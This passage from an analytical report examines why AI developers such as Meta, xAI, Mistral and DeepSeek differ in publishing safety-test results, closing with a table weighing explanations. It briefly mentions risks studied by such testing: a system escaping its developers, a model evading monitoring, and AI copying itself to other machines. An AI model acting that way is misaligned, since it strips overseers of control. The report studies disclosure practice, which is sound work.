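A company whose leaders doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe has less reason to look for signs of one. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" the risks from the most advanced models and sometimes dismisses them. Mistral's sparse documents are consistent with this. But the institute campaigns on these risks, so it may count ordinary disagreement about their size as downplaying them.

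xAI has expressed doubts of its own. In December 2025, xAI described many loss-of-control scenarios as speculative, including one in which a superintelligent system escapes its developers. It also wrote that its models "naturally tend to refuse malicious requests" even without specific safety training. These views may help explain why its early cards measured lying and flattery but not whether Grok could evade monitoring. They don't explain its detailed scores for biology and hacking.

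The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI has no such team, it has published at least six model cards without one. But xAI didn't answer the institute's questionnaire, so it may have safety staff the institute didn't know about.

Meta made its staffing more visible in 2026, when its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* credited a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and a security team, and named a contact. Meta's framework makes the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for such reports and requires the Chief AI Officer to provide enough people, money and computing power for the work. A named executive with a budget and a duty to publish probably makes a report more likely, but Meta may have created the job because it had already decided to publish.

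Cost could matter for smaller companies. Qian writes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic, and that Chinese developers paid roughly an eighth of what leading American ones did. Expert red-teaming and uplift studies take people away from building models, so a small company might reasonably leave them to a government institute.

This explanation applies only to the expensive tests. Even a small team can run WMDP, and Moonshot published automated attacks on Kimi K2 soon after releasing it. If the *South China Morning Post*'s source is right, DeepSeek has also tested for severe risks, so it has already paid most of the cost.

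Cost explains even less about Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba has people working on safety in both the Qwen team and the wider company's security team. Yet Alibaba published no tests of dangerous capabilities for Qwen 3.5 Max.

Company size didn't determine who answered the institute's questionnaire either, since Z.ai replied and the larger Alibaba didn't. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown little interest at first but that the survey was now influencing their internal discussions. He has an obvious reason to say so, but more than half of the companies did take part in 2026.

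### Whether Chinese officials discourage disclosure

Some observers think that Chinese companies test for severe risks but consider it unwise to publish the results. Chang and Hsiao make this argument in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, an article for the technology news outlet DIGITIMES Asia. They write that officials in Beijing watch closely for threats from AI, so companies stay quiet to avoid damaging market confidence. Regulators and investors might be reluctant to accept a model known to be risky.

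In the United States, by contrast, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising, according to Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore. If she is right, the same finding could attract investors to an American company and put them off a Chinese one.

The argument is plausible but thinly sourced. The claim that DeepSeek ran a private evaluation comes from the *South China Morning Post*'s unnamed source, and Sun is the only named person Chang and Hsiao cite on the reasons for secrecy. They quote no Chinese official or company employee who says the government discourages publication, and DeepSeek didn't comment.

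Public evidence is mixed on whether Chinese institutions are reluctant to embarrass individual companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology kept most of its test results anonymous, which suggests some reluctance. But Chang and Hsiao themselves describe a public warning from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines. That warning drew attention to recent versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

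DeepSeek published R1's poor jailbreak results and Alibaba's researchers described ROME's misbehaviour, so Chinese companies can evidently disclose some embarrassing findings. A company may still find it harder than a state laboratory to publish bad news about its own product. Chinese companies may also consider results on biological weapons more sensitive, but there is no direct evidence for this. Mistral, which does not answer to Chinese officials, has been just as quiet about those weapons.

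### Criticism, reviewers and promises

xAI published its Grok 4 card only after outsiders had criticised it for releasing the model without one. The timing suggests that the criticism helped, but xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the European code by then. It may also have planned the card from the start and simply finished it late.

DeepSeek's R1 is better evidence that outsiders can get a developer to report, because the team added detail on safety after *Nature*'s reviewers commented. The reviewers had unusual leverage because a journal can refuse to publish a paper. DeepSeek released V4 without going through a journal first, and again left out safety results.

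Criticism alone seems to have had less effect on Mistral. The press covered Enkrypt AI's findings about the Pixtral models in 2025, and Mistral released Large 3 later that year without publishing any dangerous-capability tests. The refusal figures for Large 4 may be a partial response, but they cover only cybersecurity.

Voluntary commitments have had equally mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Meta was one of six companies that scored at least 60%. The study doesn't cover xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers because they hadn't made these commitments.

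The scores measure public evidence, so a company that kept a promise privately got no credit, even though most of the commitments did not require publication. Still, Wang and colleagues point out that the promises were often vague and that nobody had set up a system to check whether companies kept them. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Membership may have encouraged them to do more, or companies that already took the promises seriously may have been more likely to join.

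The White House commitments included testing for chemical, biological and cyber risks and reporting publicly on safety evaluations. That could help explain Meta's detailed studies in 2024. But the commitments were still in place when Meta published the much less detailed Llama 4 card in 2025, so they can't explain the decline.

The Seoul commitments were more specific, but they can't alone explain the uneven reporting, because Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai all signed them. Meta published its framework on time, xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and there is no sign of a framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

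A company can also weaken its promises while publishing more. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near dangerous thresholds. These four companies still publish the most detailed test results.

### Comparing the explanations

The number of developers is too small to separate these causes, and several causes often changed at once. Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, Meta set up a new laboratory, nearly caught up with the leaders, closed its weights and may have come under a new law. Any of these changes, or a combination of them, could have led to the longer reports. R1 is a single case, but it allows a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek had already released the model when it published safety results after reviewers asked for more.

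The table shows how well each explanation fits each developer's record. "Other Chinese developers" means Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot.

| Explanation | Meta | xAI | Mistral | DeepSeek | Other Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Partly: fuller reports in 2026, but also detailed studies in 2024 | Partly: framework follows SB 53, but cards came earlier | Fits: reports mainly to a regulator | Fits: no duty to publish tests for severe risks | Fits: no duty to publish tests for severe risks |
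| Open weights | Partly: Llama 3.1 was open and well documented | Poor fit: Grok 4 was closed and had no card at launch | Fits | Partly: published damaging results for R1, but late | Partly: Moonshot published attacks on Kimi K2 early |
| Distance from the leaders | Fits | Poor fit: Grok 4 was highly capable | Partly: trails overall but claims a leading cyber model | Weak: about eight months behind | Weak: a few months behind in cybersecurity |
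| Beliefs and staff | Fits: named team and executive | Unclear: no visible safety team, but many scores | Fits, on the Future of Life Institute's account | Unclear | Poor fit for Alibaba, which has safety staff |
| Cost | Poor fit | Poor fit | Possible for expensive tests | Possible for expensive tests | Poor fit for Alibaba |
| Official sensitivity in China | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possible, but thinly sourced | Possible, but Z.ai disclosed its delay |
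| Outside pressure | Unclear | Fits: card followed criticism | Weak: little change after the Pixtral findings | Fits for R1 | Unclear: Moonshot began a review, with no reported findings |
| Voluntary promises | Partly: framework on time, but a thin Llama 4 card | Partly: final framework came late | Poor fit: signed at Seoul, no framework | Poor fit: signed Chinese commitments, no safety section for V4 | Poor fit for Z.ai: signed at Seoul, no framework |
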